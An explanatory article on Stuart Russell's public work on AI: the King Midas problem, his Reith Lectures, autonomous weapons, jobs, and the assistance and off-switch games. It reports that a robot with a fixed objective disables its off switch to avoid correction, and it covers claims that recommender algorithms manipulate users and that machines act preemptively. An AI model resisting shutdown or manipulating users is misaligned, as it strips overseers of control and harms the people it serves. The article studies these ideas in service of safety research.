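# Stuart Russell as public communicator and policy witness on artificial intelligence

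## Who is Stuart Russell, and what is the problem of control?

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2013 he has also campaigned publicly, first against weapons that choose their own targets and then, more broadly, about the danger that people will lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Between 2021 and 2023 he presented that second warning to BBC radio listeners, the AI industry and the US Senate.

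### Career and standing

Russell studied physics at Oxford and computer science at Stanford, and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986. Some of his research is on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what someone wants by watching what they do. His later proposals for safe AI grew out of this work. The Royal Society's profile, *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS*, also credits him with a monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so he has worked on arms control as both an engineer and a campaigner.

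According to the same profile, the textbook is used in over 1,500 universities in 135 countries. A 2023 profile in TIME gives nearly identical figures but takes them from the book's own website, so they are the authors' count. The book is still probably the main reason people outside the field took his warnings seriously. People who cannot assess a technical claim have to consider who is making it, and anyone can understand what it means to have written the standard textbook. When an article in *MIT Technology Review* claimed that real AI scientists were not worried about an existential threat, Russell co-wrote the rebuttal, and his standing in the field was part of the evidence against the claim. Writing the textbook shows that he knows how AI systems work, but forecasting when machines will overtake people or judging what a new law would do takes different skills.

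In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley. Most of the initial money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, and more than $12 million followed. The funder considered his public role as well as his research. Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) reports that Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on reducing these risks, and that it considered him "an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field". According to WGBH's *Stuart J. Russell*, he has since co-chaired the World Economic Forum's council on AI and an expert group on AI futures at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

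### The standard model and the King Midas problem

Russell's argument starts from the way engineers usually build AI, which he calls the standard model. People set an objective, and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Under this model, progress in AI means that machines get better at achieving the objective, while people still choose it.

Some machines are too simple to have an objective. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, a profile for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers know that the owner wants a clean floor, but the Roomba only follows a procedure that they expect to work. If a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the Roomba smears the mess around the living room.

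Kumar then imagines a domestic robot of the late 2020s whose owner asks it for a tasty, high-protein dinner. She has forgotten to buy meat, so the robot cooks her cat.

The robot in this story makes no mistake in its reasoning. Suppose it gives every possible dinner a score, S, for taste and protein. The owner cares about a different score, V, which equals S minus a very large penalty if the cat dies. She never mentioned the penalty because it didn't occur to her that she needed to. Whenever there is meat in the fridge, the same dinner scores highest on both S and V, so the robot looks safe. On the first evening without meat, cooking the cat scores highest on S but not on V, and the robot follows S. A less capable robot would have failed to catch the cat and served lentils. The research abstract that Kumar reproduces for Russell's project states more generally that better decision-making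 can bring great benefits when a machine's objective matches human values, but may make the outcome worse when it does not.

Russell uses the term "King Midas problem" for any harm that results when a machine pursues exactly the objective it was given and that objective was wrong or incomplete. In the legend, Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food, drink and family turned to gold too. A machine can cause this kind of harm without malice or consciousness.

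Adding the cat to the objective would still leave out the goldfish, the neighbour's rabbit and everything else the owner values but has never had reason to list. Russell doubts that the list can ever be finished. He told Kumar that what people ask for is evidence of what they want, and that this evidence can be wrong. His remedy is a machine that starts out unsure what people want and has to keep learning it from them.

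### From a bad objective to a loss of control

The owner in the story can still switch the robot off before it gets to the goldfish. Russell uses "the problem of control" to mean the question of how people can permanently keep power over machines more capable than themselves. The problem becomes pressing when people can no longer switch the machines off.

Russell summarizes his argument on the Future of Life Institute's page *Stuart Russell*. He argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, and that people will eventually build systems with superhuman intelligence. They will then need some way of "retaining power, forever" over machines much stronger than they are.

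This argument assumes that machines' objectives will differ from people's, since powerful machines with exactly the same objectives as people would be no threat. The King Midas problem supports that assumption. If people cannot state their objectives completely, a machine built on the standard model will probably have a flawed one, and it will also have a reason to resist correction. Russell and his Berkeley colleagues made this last claim precise with a small mathematical model, the off-switch game. A robot in the game can announce its plan and wait, which gives a person the chance to switch it off, or it can go ahead regardless. As Kumar reports the result, a robot with a fixed objective goes ahead and disables the switch. The robot needs no survival instinct to do this, because it cannot achieve its objective while it is off and, being certain of that objective, has nothing to learn from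 the person's objection.

The word "forever" sets a demanding standard. With a one per cent risk of losing control each year, people would have only about a 37 per cent chance of still being in control after a century. This helps explain why Russell describes his research goal as AI that is *provably* beneficial to humans. For most technologies a low failure rate is good enough, because people can repair the damage and try again.

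The premise most open to dispute is that people will build such systems. Russell's worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across all relevant tasks, which he also calls general-purpose AI. He has usually declined to rest his case on a date. The rebuttal in *MIT Technology Review* instead used a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust experts who call something impossible, but it isn't evidence that AGI is near, since many other things experts called impossible have remained so.

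### *Human Compatible*

Russell set out his full case for general readers in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which Viking published in October 2019. He argued that the field's standard model is fundamentally mistaken. A machine with a fixed objective grows more dangerous as it grows more capable, because nobody can write down everything that people care about. He argued that safety research had to begin immediately, because nobody knew when superhuman AI would arrive or how long it would take to learn to make it safe. Russell did not expect the field to stop voluntarily. Human-level AI could be worth many trillions of dollars, and he held that economic pressure on that scale made further progress inevitable. He wanted the field to build machines that defer to people because they are uncertain about people's preferences, and he also wanted tighter governance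 of research.

His later support for a pause is a little surprising given that view of progress, though a temporary pause is compatible with eventual progress. His estimate of the time available had clearly changed. In 2023 he told TIME that what mattered was whether general-purpose AI or a way to make it safe would come first, and that the AI now seemed much more likely to come first.

Two critics of the book objected to its central kind of example, a brilliant machine with a terrible plan. Russell imagined a robot that restores the oceans to a healthy acidity and asphyxiates humanity in the process. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, reviewing the book in *Nature*, saw no intelligence in such a robot. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in the *New York Times* that general intelligence requires common sense, values and social judgement, which would temper the machine's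 actions.

Some of this disagreement is about what "capability" means. In his research, Russell uses the word narrowly, for the ability to select good actions in pursuit of a given objective. A machine can be extremely capable in that sense and still disregard whatever its objective leaves out. Mitchell still raises a factual question, which is whether machines clever enough to outwit people will also acquire human common sense. They may, but a robot that knows people love their cats may still have an objective that gives this knowledge no weight. The critics would need to show why having the knowledge should lead a machine to give it weight.

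### Public work before 2021

Russell first campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons, machines that select and kill people without a human decision. According to TIME, his campaigning began with an email from Human Rights Watch in 2013, after which he became a vocal advocate of a ban.

In May 2014 Russell joined three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, in writing an article for the *Independent*. Prompted by a Johnny Depp film, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) warned readers in *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. They listed the dangers in order of how soon they might arrive, from autonomous weapons to economic upheaval to machines beyond human control. On the last, they argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human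 brain does, and that a machine able to improve its own design might surpass humans very quickly. They made a case that the danger is possible but did not explain how control would be lost, and they did not mention the King Midas problem.

Russell reused some of the article's material for years. The article called success in creating AI the biggest event in human history, and he used that phrase as the title of his first BBC lecture. It also asked how people would respond if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. In *Human Compatible*, the aliens send an email and receive an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

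The film *Slaughterbots* followed in 2017. In this short fictional film, swarms of small, cheap drones hunt down and kill selected people. Russell made it with the Future of Life Institute and appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists. He presented it in Geneva at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held during a UN meeting on conventional weapons (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). The event took place on 13 November, the opening day of the first session of a group of government experts on autonomous weapons.

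Diplomats there were debating what counts as a truly autonomous machine, and Russell told Gizmodo that such philosophical distinctions were irrelevant while weapons of mass destruction were moving ahead. The reply from the UN side also missed his point. Digital Trends' *'Slaughterbots' video is a real plea from scientists* quotes Amandeep Gill, India's disarmament ambassador, who assured the meeting that "the robots are not taking over the world" and that humans were still in charge. But the drones in the film are dangerous because they do what the humans in charge of them want. Hawking, Russell and colleagues had already drawn this distinction in 2014, when they wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on whether anyone can. Russell has campaigned on both questions, and an audience could easily confuse them.

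### Ties to the Future of Life Institute

The institute behind *Slaughterbots* also published the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, so Russell's ties to the institute are relevant to judging how independent his support for the letter was. Tegmark, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the institute in March 2014.

Russell was an adviser to the Future of Life Institute from early on. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, on the gift that paid for the institute's first research grants, names him as a member of its scientific advisory board. An archived encyclopaedia entry, *Future of Life Institute*, still listed him and Musk on the 14-person board in March 2022, a year before the letter. It is unclear whether or when his role ended, because the institute's *Our people*, in a copy from March 2026, lists directors and staff but no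 advisory board.

Russell also received money from the Future of Life Institute. Its *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced awards, funded by Musk and Open Philanthropy, to 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants. Kumar lists $342,727 as the recommended amount for Russell's project. Conn adds that the institute was one of CHAI's smaller funders.

The 2014 article told readers that little serious research on the dangers was going on outside four named non-profit institutes. Tegmark had co-founded one of them, the Future of Life Institute, two months earlier. Moss (2014), writing for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, notes that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of another, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The author notes under the article list university posts, books and prizes, but not these connections.

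None of this suggests that the institute bought his opinions. Around the time of the Human Rights Watch email, before the institute existed, he was already asking what would happen if AI succeeded, and the institute's research grant was roughly six per cent of what Open Philanthropy gave to start CHAI. But he had advised the pause letter's publisher for years and had helped make and promote its films. His signature therefore adds less independent support than his academic standing alone would suggest, though his arguments have to be judged on their merits whoever funds him.

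### Three occasions

The first of the three occasions was the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks by a leading thinker. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021) notes that no computer scientist had given them before. Russell recorded four lectures in front of audiences around the United Kingdom in the autumn of 2021, and BBC Radio 4 broadcast them between 1 and 22 December.

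In March 2023, Russell and more than 30,000 others signed the pause letter, a public request to the laboratories that build the largest AI systems. On 25 July 2023, he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate, whose members could turn his proposals into legislation.

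## How did the Reith Lectures explain the problem to radio listeners?

The BBC founded the Reith Lectures in 1948 in honour of John Reith, its first director-general, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the first series. They have run almost every year since, though in 1992 the BBC could not find a lecturer, according to Scott's *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, an academic paper on one of Stuart Russell's lectures. Stuart Russell was the first computer scientist to give the lectures. His series, *Living with Artificial Intelligence*, went out on Radio 4 and the World Service, and the journalist Anita Anand chaired it and took questions from the audience.

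In October 2021 CHAI announced that Russell would argue that the field's current approach to AI is wrong, and that if people continue with it, they will have less and less control over AI while its effect on their lives grows. He made that argument in the first lecture, discussed war and work in the second and third, and set out his remedy in the fourth. Because radio listeners cannot see equations or diagrams, he relied on stories, some of which he had already used in *Human Compatible*.

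### "The Biggest Event in Human History"

Russell gave the first lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in the British Library, London, and Radio 4 broadcast it on 1 December. He traced thinking about AI back to Aristotle, according to the BBC's *The Biggest Event in Human History* (2021). *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an essay that covers much of the same ground, shows why. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means, not ends. AI researchers adopted a similar idea of rationality, in which a machine is intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. That definition leaves open where the objectives come from, and under the standard model people supply them.

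The lecture then described some successes. The New Statesman (2021) mentions Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which demonstrated on television in 1956 that it had learned to beat its creator, and a self-driving Mercedes that drove on the autobahn in 1987. Machines like these are good at one thing. The Day's *the most profound change in human history* gives the example of a search engine, which has a far better memory than any person but cannot plan.

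General-purpose AI would have no such limits. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), by a writer who was in the audience, quotes Russell's list of what it might do, including designing bridges, cooking dinner for a hundred guests and teaching a child to read. Even without new inventions, he argued, a machine with all of humanity's knowledge and skills could apply existing technology more cheaply and on a greater scale, giving everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living. The essay puts this at almost a tenfold rise in world output, a gain Russell valued at about 14 quadrillion dollars.

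This promise supports his view, familiar from *Human Compatible*, that economic pressure will keep the field moving. He therefore asks what happens if the field succeeds. The essay quotes Alan Turing's answer from 1951, that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control.

Russell explained that this could happen when a machine pursues a fixed objective. Tomorrow's Company's *Guilty* (2021) recounts that he told the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice. The apprentice orders brooms to fetch water, sets no limit, and nearly drowns. Unlike Midas, he notices his mistake in time, but he still cannot stop the brooms. Russell concluded that anyone who puts the wrong objective into a super-intelligent machine creates "a conflict that we are bound to lose".

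Russell also reused the example of the robot that cooks the cat, this time to feed children. In the version in *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, a BBC article that accompanied the series, the robot does not understand that the cat's "sentimental value is far more important than its nutritional value".

Russell answered the possible objection that the owner should have given better instructions by retelling the story about the oceans from *Human Compatible*, set this time at a future UN climate conference, COP36. The delegates who ask the AI system for help know about the danger of narrow objectives and try to allow for it, but its solution still uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also gave the less dramatic example of a self-driving car, which has to balance speed, safety, legality, the comfort of its passengers and politeness to other drivers. Engineers have found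 it very difficult to say how much each should count, even though driving is a narrow task compared with running an economy.

The two examples support different claims. The car shows that a complete objective is hard to write. The oceans story is meant to show that an incomplete one can be fatal, but it does so only if the conference lets the machine start the reaction without first asking what else the reaction would do. Russell therefore also needs the claim that a sufficiently capable machine would act before people could check or stop it. The essay includes this claim, stating that machines may take "preemptive steps" to ensure they achieve the stated objective.

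The lectures were meant to make listeners want a different kind of machine, one that is uncertain about what people want and so asks permission and accepts being switched off. Russell left the details to the fourth lecture. He said that general-purpose AI was a long way off, and the essay, from spring 2022, dismisses as overly optimistic the idea that more data and computing power would be enough to reach it. He expected the field to move back from pure deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, towards systems built on logic and probability. A year later he signed the pause letter, which was about deep learning systems that laboratories had made more capable largely by adding data and computing power.

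### The social media example

To illustrate a danger that might be decades away, Russell used a harm that listeners could recognise in 2021, caused by the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. He said that these algorithms are not particularly intelligent, yet have "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history".

The platforms gave these algorithms the objective of getting users to click. The designers expected the algorithms to learn what each user likes and show more of it. Russell, quoted in the New Statesman, said that they instead learned to change the user's mind, "by making the user more predictable". It is easier to find things that a predictable person will click on, and users with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable. So the algorithms pushed people towards extremes, which could happen without anyone at the companies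 wanting it.

The social media example shows the King Midas problem in a product that most listeners used, and it suggests that if simple algorithms can do this much damage, capable ones could do far more. It also introduces a kind of failure missing from the cat story, where the robot achieves its objective by cooking the cat. The social media algorithm achieves its objective by changing the person whose wishes it was supposed to serve.

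Russell has made the claim repeatedly, including in *Human Compatible* and in an interview after the lectures, eTrade for all's *The promises and perils of AI*. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the book's version, calls it "pretty bold and surprising" and asks for evidence.

An example with invented numbers shows why an algorithm might behave in this way. Suppose a user with moderate views clicks on 20 of every 100 items, and the same user with extreme views would click on 40. If the algorithm leaves the user's views alone, the next 100 items produce 20 clicks. If it uses the first 20 items to show provocative material that makes the user's views extreme, the user mostly ignores those items and clicks on only 2, but the remaining 80 produce 32 clicks, for a total of 34. An algorithm that counts clicks over the whole period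 would therefore do better by changing the user's views. An algorithm that counts only the next click would never show the provocative material, because it gets fewer clicks at first.

Whether Russell is right therefore depends partly on how the platforms trained their algorithms. His description fits reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience to collect as much reward as possible over time. But many prediction systems learn from past examples to estimate what will happen next. A feed that uses such estimates to show people what they are most likely to click could still change them, since someone who sees more and more of one kind of material may come to like it. That would still be a harm from a badly chosen objective, but a less alarming one than Russell described, in which an algorithm learns to manipulate people because manipulation increases its reward.

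His account also claims that people with extreme views are easier to predict and that the feeds made them extreme. People with extreme views may simply use social media more, so finding that heavy users hold such views would not establish the second claim. A better test would randomly assign users to either a feed in date order or the ranked feed. If the views of the group with the ranked feed became more extreme, the ranking would be responsible. The researchers would also have to check whether that group's clicks became easier to predict, since ordinary worries about polarisation don't include that claim.

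In the passages that the New Statesman and the forum post quote, Russell explains why an algorithm might change its users, but he gives no measurements showing that any algorithm did. The New Statesman's reviewer was satisfied anyway and added that "we've all witnessed the results". People have witnessed angry politics on social media, which could have several causes.

Russell was more careful in the 2022 essay, which does not mention social media algorithms. He writes that a machine "may, by subtly influencing the environment," gradually mould people's preferences until they are easier to satisfy, and he lists this among the unsolved problems for his own approach. The essay's wording is easier to defend than the broadcast's, which presented a possible mechanism as something that had happened.

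The broader argument does not depend on the manipulation claim. A platform that rewards clicks will promote whatever gets them, including things users later regret spending time on, which is enough to show that clicks are a poor substitute for what people value. Without the manipulation claim, though, the warning is weaker, because it includes no example of a machine acting on people in a way its makers did not foresee.

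### Why consciousness does not matter

Russell wanted to dispel the idea, which many listeners would have picked up from films, that AI becomes dangerous when a machine becomes conscious and turns against humanity. *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary by the World Socialist Movement, a political group, records that he treated machine consciousness as irrelevant.

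In the essay, Russell argues that a machine doesn't need objectives of its own to be dangerous, because the flawed ones people give it are enough. He compares this to a genie granting three wishes, where the third wish is always to undo the first two.

This is sound as far as control is concerned. A chess program beats its opponent whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness could still matter to how people ought to treat machines. The film version also falsely reassures people, because someone who thinks the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious can look at any existing system, see no sign of a mind, and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Russell had heard this reasoning from officials responsible for weapons, and he told the story in his next lecture.

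### "AI in Warfare"

Russell recorded the second lecture on 3 November in the Whitworth Hall at Manchester University, and Radio 4 broadcast it on 8 December. The BBC's *AI in warfare* (2021) introduced it as a discussion of why major powers are developing autonomous weapons, whether it is moral to create algorithms that decide to kill, and what the international community could do. As Scott points out, Russell said almost nothing in the lecture about other military uses of AI, such as supplying troops or helping commanders sort through information.

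Common Dreams (2022) quotes Russell rejecting the common view that autonomous weapons are science fiction: "You can buy them today. They are advertised on the web."

Russell's main example was the Kargu, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate that can carry a kilogram of explosives. Its maker, which he called an arm of the Turkish government, advertised "anti-personnel autonomous hits" on targets the drone would select using images and face recognition. He also cited a UN report that Kargus had hunted people in Libya in 2020.

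The advertisement is good evidence that a company was offering such a weapon, though advertisements can exaggerate, and Common Dreams notes that the company later changed its website to emphasise human control. The evidence from Libya is less clear than the lecture suggested. Russell's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) quotes the UN report as saying that retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged", but the word "autonomously" is Russell's and appears outside the quotation. A person could have chosen those targets from a distance. Russell's broader claim that the necessary technology already existed does not depend on what happened in Libya.

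That claim is based on the components an autonomous weapon needs: a vehicle, a way of perceiving its surroundings, the ability to make tactical decisions, and something to kill with. Russell argues in the article that all of these existed by 2015. Combining them is in one respect easier than building a self-driving car, because a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army, while a car must hardly ever make a mistake.

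A weapon can be autonomous without having a mind. A US deputy secretary of defense once assured Russell that his experts saw "no risk of accidentally creating SkyNet", the system in the *Terminator* films that becomes conscious and tries to exterminate humanity. Russell had not asked about that risk. In the article he explains that a weapon is autonomous in the same way as a chess program. People write the program and press start, but it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before and chooses its own moves.

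Russell thinks the objection that autonomous weapons will kill civilians by mistake is the wrong one to concentrate on. Supporters can answer that machines will eventually recognise targets better than frightened soldiers do, and they may be right. But they are assuming that armies will use these weapons much as they now use remotely piloted drones. Civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improves if more groups use the weapons, more often and for other purposes.

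His own objection is that autonomous weapons can be used in huge numbers, which is why he calls them weapons of mass destruction. Flying a thousand remotely piloted drones takes about a thousand pilots, while autonomous drones need none. In the article he describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill one person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and a few people could launch them all. They could pick out every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would leave the buildings standing, and an attacker could go from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line. In the lecture he stressed that they would eventually be cheap enough for anyone to obtain.

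Russell wanted listeners to support a treaty banning these weapons, and he cited existing bans on biological and chemical weapons, landmines and blinding lasers as reasons for optimism. According to the article, he tried to appeal to governments' self-interest because they distrust each other's morals, so moral appeals would not be enough. Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that cheap weapons of mass killing would make the United States less safe. Russell thinks the same reasoning applies to small drones.

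Countries discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons could not agree in 2021 on a ban or even a definition, with the United States and Russia leading the opposition. In the article, Russell considers a compromise that would ban only small anti-personnel weapons. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles under 400 grams. He would accept such a deal but prefers a complete ban.

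His argument about numbers doesn't justify that preference by itself. A ban on small weapons would rule out the container with a million drones but still let countries build autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft, which nobody can mass-produce for a few dollars each. To justify a complete ban, Russell also has to argue that machines should never decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing against any limit on size. Both are reasonable, but the first is the kind of moral argument he expected governments to ignore.

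### "AI in the Economy"

Russell gave the third lecture at Edinburgh University, and Radio 4 broadcast it on 15 December. The BBC's *AI in the economy* (2021) framed it around a question from the economist John Maynard Keynes: if people are born to strive, what will they do when machines carry out most of the work? According to the Blavatnik School of Government, Russell and Daniel Susskind of Oxford had recently led a project on the future of work that involved holding workshops and interviewing 14 leading economists.

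Keynes called the danger "technological unemployment" but, as Susskind (2026) complains, never explained why people might fail to find new uses for their labour. Many economists have regarded the fear as a mistake, because earlier machines destroyed some jobs and created others. Russell answered that technology can first create jobs and then destroy them. At first it makes a product cheaper, so more people buy it and employment rises. Once everybody has as much of the product as they want, further improvements only reduce the number of workers. A graph of employment against technology therefore looks like an upside-down U.

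He illustrated this with a paintbrush, and made-up numbers for a town of 5,000 households show the effect. With a tiny brush, painting a house takes 10,000 hours. Only the richest household can afford it, so painters have 10,000 hours of work. A normal brush cuts the job to 100 hours. A thousand households now pay for it, and painters have 100,000 hours of work. Then a machine cuts the job to one hour. All 5,000 households have their houses painted, but this takes only 5,000 hours of work. A painter who had seen the first improvement create more work would have good reason to expect the same from the second.

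An economist could object that households that save money on painting will spend it on something else, such as restaurant meals, and that painters can become cooks. Russell accepted that this "wealth effect" exists. It worked in the past because some industries were hiring while others were cutting jobs. He argued that AGI would push "virtually all sectors into decreased employment", so the painters would have no other industry to move to.

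The argument depends on the machines being general. If AI takes over half of all tasks and people remain better at the rest, cheaper goods could still increase demand for the work people do. Russell told his audience that most experts thought AGI plausible within the next few decades, so he was describing a risk that depends on AGI arriving rather than making a near-term economic forecast.

Russell's most memorable comparison was between workers and horses. Early in the twentieth century, he said, technology put tens of millions of horses out of work, and "their 'new job' was to be pet food and glue". He added that human workers might be less compliant. The comparison shows that nothing in economics guarantees a worker a job at a wage worth having. It is less useful for predicting what would happen to people, because they can own shares in the machines and vote for governments that tax them.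 Russell recognised this. He expected automation to increase inequality and said he knew of no near-term solution "other than redistribution".

Some economists favour a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but the money would not settle what people should do all day. Other economists consider it an admission of failure and fear a future like the film *Wall-E*, in which robots do all the work and people have become fat and helpless. Russell suggested that people would do best in work where they deal directly with others, as psychotherapists, tutors, social workers, companions and carers. "We can still supply our humanity," he said. He wanted society to raise the pay and status of such work and, according to the BBC, to invest more in the humanities and the arts.

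This is harder to reconcile with the first lecture, where Russell included teaching a child to read among the things AGI would do. If a machine can teach reading as well as any tutor and costs almost nothing, parents will need another reason to hire the tutor. People may still have a reason to hire a human companion, since many want company from someone who actually enjoys theirs. Russell's proposal will succeed to the extent that people care about who does a job and not only how well it is done. How much they care will probably vary a lot between the occupations on his list.

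### Weapons, jobs and the wrong objective

The second and third lectures describe harms from machines that work correctly, such as a drone that kills the people its owner wants dead or a robot that paints a house better than the painter it replaces. Someone chooses the harm the drone does, while the harm from the robot follows from thousands of sensible decisions by employers and customers. Neither is a King Midas problem, because nobody has given the machine the wrong objective.

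In his essay, Russell lists autonomous weapons and the loss of human roles among the concerns that AI already raises "even in its present state", then sets them aside to discuss general-purpose AI. The lectures had a broader brief, because the BBC had commissioned a series about living with AI, and CHAI announced that they would cover its effects on jobs, military conflict and human behaviour. Russell had also campaigned longer on weapons than on any other subject, and jobs, according to the BBC's article, are what worry most people about AI.

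The subjects overlap with his main argument at some points. Military planners worry that an autonomous system could misread a false alarm and retaliate, starting a war that nobody wanted, which would be a loss of control in the ordinary sense. The connection to jobs comes from the first lecture, where Russell noted that people have called corporations "profit-maximising algorithms" and said it was silly to blame them because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". On this view, a company that dismisses its staff resembles the robot with the cat, because it pursues the objective that society gave it, and that objective leaves out something people care about. The comparison is illuminating, but it implies that the law needs redesigning rather than the machine.

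The lectures called for three different kinds of action, which a listener who heard them as a single warning about AI could easily have missed. Uncertainty about what people want would make the kitchen robot ask before it cooked the cat. It would not protect the victims of a drone that was uncertain only about its commander's wishes, because the commander would approve the attack when asked. Russell therefore called for a treaty on weapons. He proposed taxes and better-paid care work to deal with unemployment.

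The third lecture connects most closely to the problem of control through the future in *Wall-E*, where people have lost power over their own lives even though their machines do just what they ask. In the essay, Russell describes the same danger using E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which humanity grows feeble while a machine runs everything. He allows that well-designed machines might notice this and step back so that people have to make an effort, but he suspects that people would find the effort tiring and choose to build slightly more helpful machines.

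## How well did the lectures convey the mathematics of his remedy?

Russell gave the last lecture, "AI: A Future for Humans", at the National Innovation Centre for Data in Newcastle, and Radio 4 broadcast it on 22 December 2021. *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), a notice from the national research funder UKRI, describes the lecture's subject as human control over increasingly capable AI systems. Russell had argued in the first lecture that the standard model is a mistake, so in this one he had to explain what should replace it.

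Russell's remedy depends on the mathematical result that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. The result holds only under certain conditions, and most of the technical criticism is about those conditions. Judging by what two listeners wrote down, the lecture conveyed the result well but did a poor job of conveying the conditions.

### The three principles

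The European Union had asked Russell whether it could turn Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics into real law, according to the World Socialist Movement. These laws, from Asimov's science fiction, forbid a robot to harm people and tell it to obey them and to protect itself. Russell replied that they were illogical and unworkable, but partly in deference to Asimov he also wrote his own ideas down as three principles. A retired family doctor, Fitton (2022), in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, copied them out for an online health forum. In slightly plainer words, they are:

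1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

Unlike Asimov's laws, Russell's principles do not tell the robot to protect itself. The robot has a reason to stay switched on only as long as that serves people. Under the third principle, it should learn from how people generally behave and from written records as well as from what people ask for, since they may be mistaken or malicious.

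Russell summed up the idea by saying that AI systems should "know they don't know the true objective", even though they must pursue it. He also wanted researchers to stop thinking of safety as something ethicists nag them about. Just as a good doctor is one who heals people, he said, a high-quality AI system should mean one that is provably beneficial to humans. He thought companies would have a financial interest in following the principles, because a disaster would bring bad publicity and compensation claims. But companies also want to be first to market, so he also called for codes of conduct.

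Russell's principles describe a mathematical problem, and he wants engineers to build machines that solve it. A listener could easily mistake the principles for rules that engineers would program into a robot for it to obey.

### The assistance game

Russell calls this problem an assistance game and defines it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay for academics in other fields. In the simplest version, two players, a human and a robot, try to maximize the same payoff function, which represents the human's preferences. Only the human knows this function. The robot starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each payoff function the human might have, and revises these probabilities as it watches what the human does.

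The assistance game grew out of Russell's earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning. Unlike in that earlier work, the human in an assistance game knows the robot is there. Someone making coffee might therefore open the cupboard slowly to show the robot where the filters are. Russell and his colleagues originally called the model "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", or CIRL, and some of its critics still use that name.

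A robot's uncertainty about human preferences changes what it does only when more evidence may arrive. If it could never learn anything more about those preferences, it could replace all the possible payoff functions with their average and behave exactly like a machine with a fixed objective. A person reaching for the off switch is evidence that the robot's plan is bad, which gives an uncertain robot a reason to defer.

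### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out when a robot has a reason to wait for that evidence. The robot in the game can act at once, announce its plan and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0.

Suppose a household robot finds a box of old papers and considers throwing them out. It assigns a probability of 0.6 that the papers are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth +40 to the owner, and 0.4 that they are letters she treasures, in which case it is worth −60. Throwing them out at once is then worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0 on average, the same as the robot switching itself off.

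If the robot asks and the owner always judges rightly, she lets it throw out rubbish and stops it from throwing out letters, so asking is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. If she chooses wrongly a tenth of the time, the robot collects the 40 a little less often and sometimes destroys the letters with her permission. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 40 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 60 = 19.2, which is still much better than acting at once.

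A robot that is certain the papers are rubbish gets 40 by acting. If it waits, the owner will wrongly stop it a tenth of the time, so waiting is worth only 36.

| What the robot does | Robot thinks rubbish has probability 0.6 | Robot is certain of rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0 | 40 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for an owner who never errs | 24 | 40 |
| Waits for an owner who errs a tenth of the time | 19.2 | 36 |

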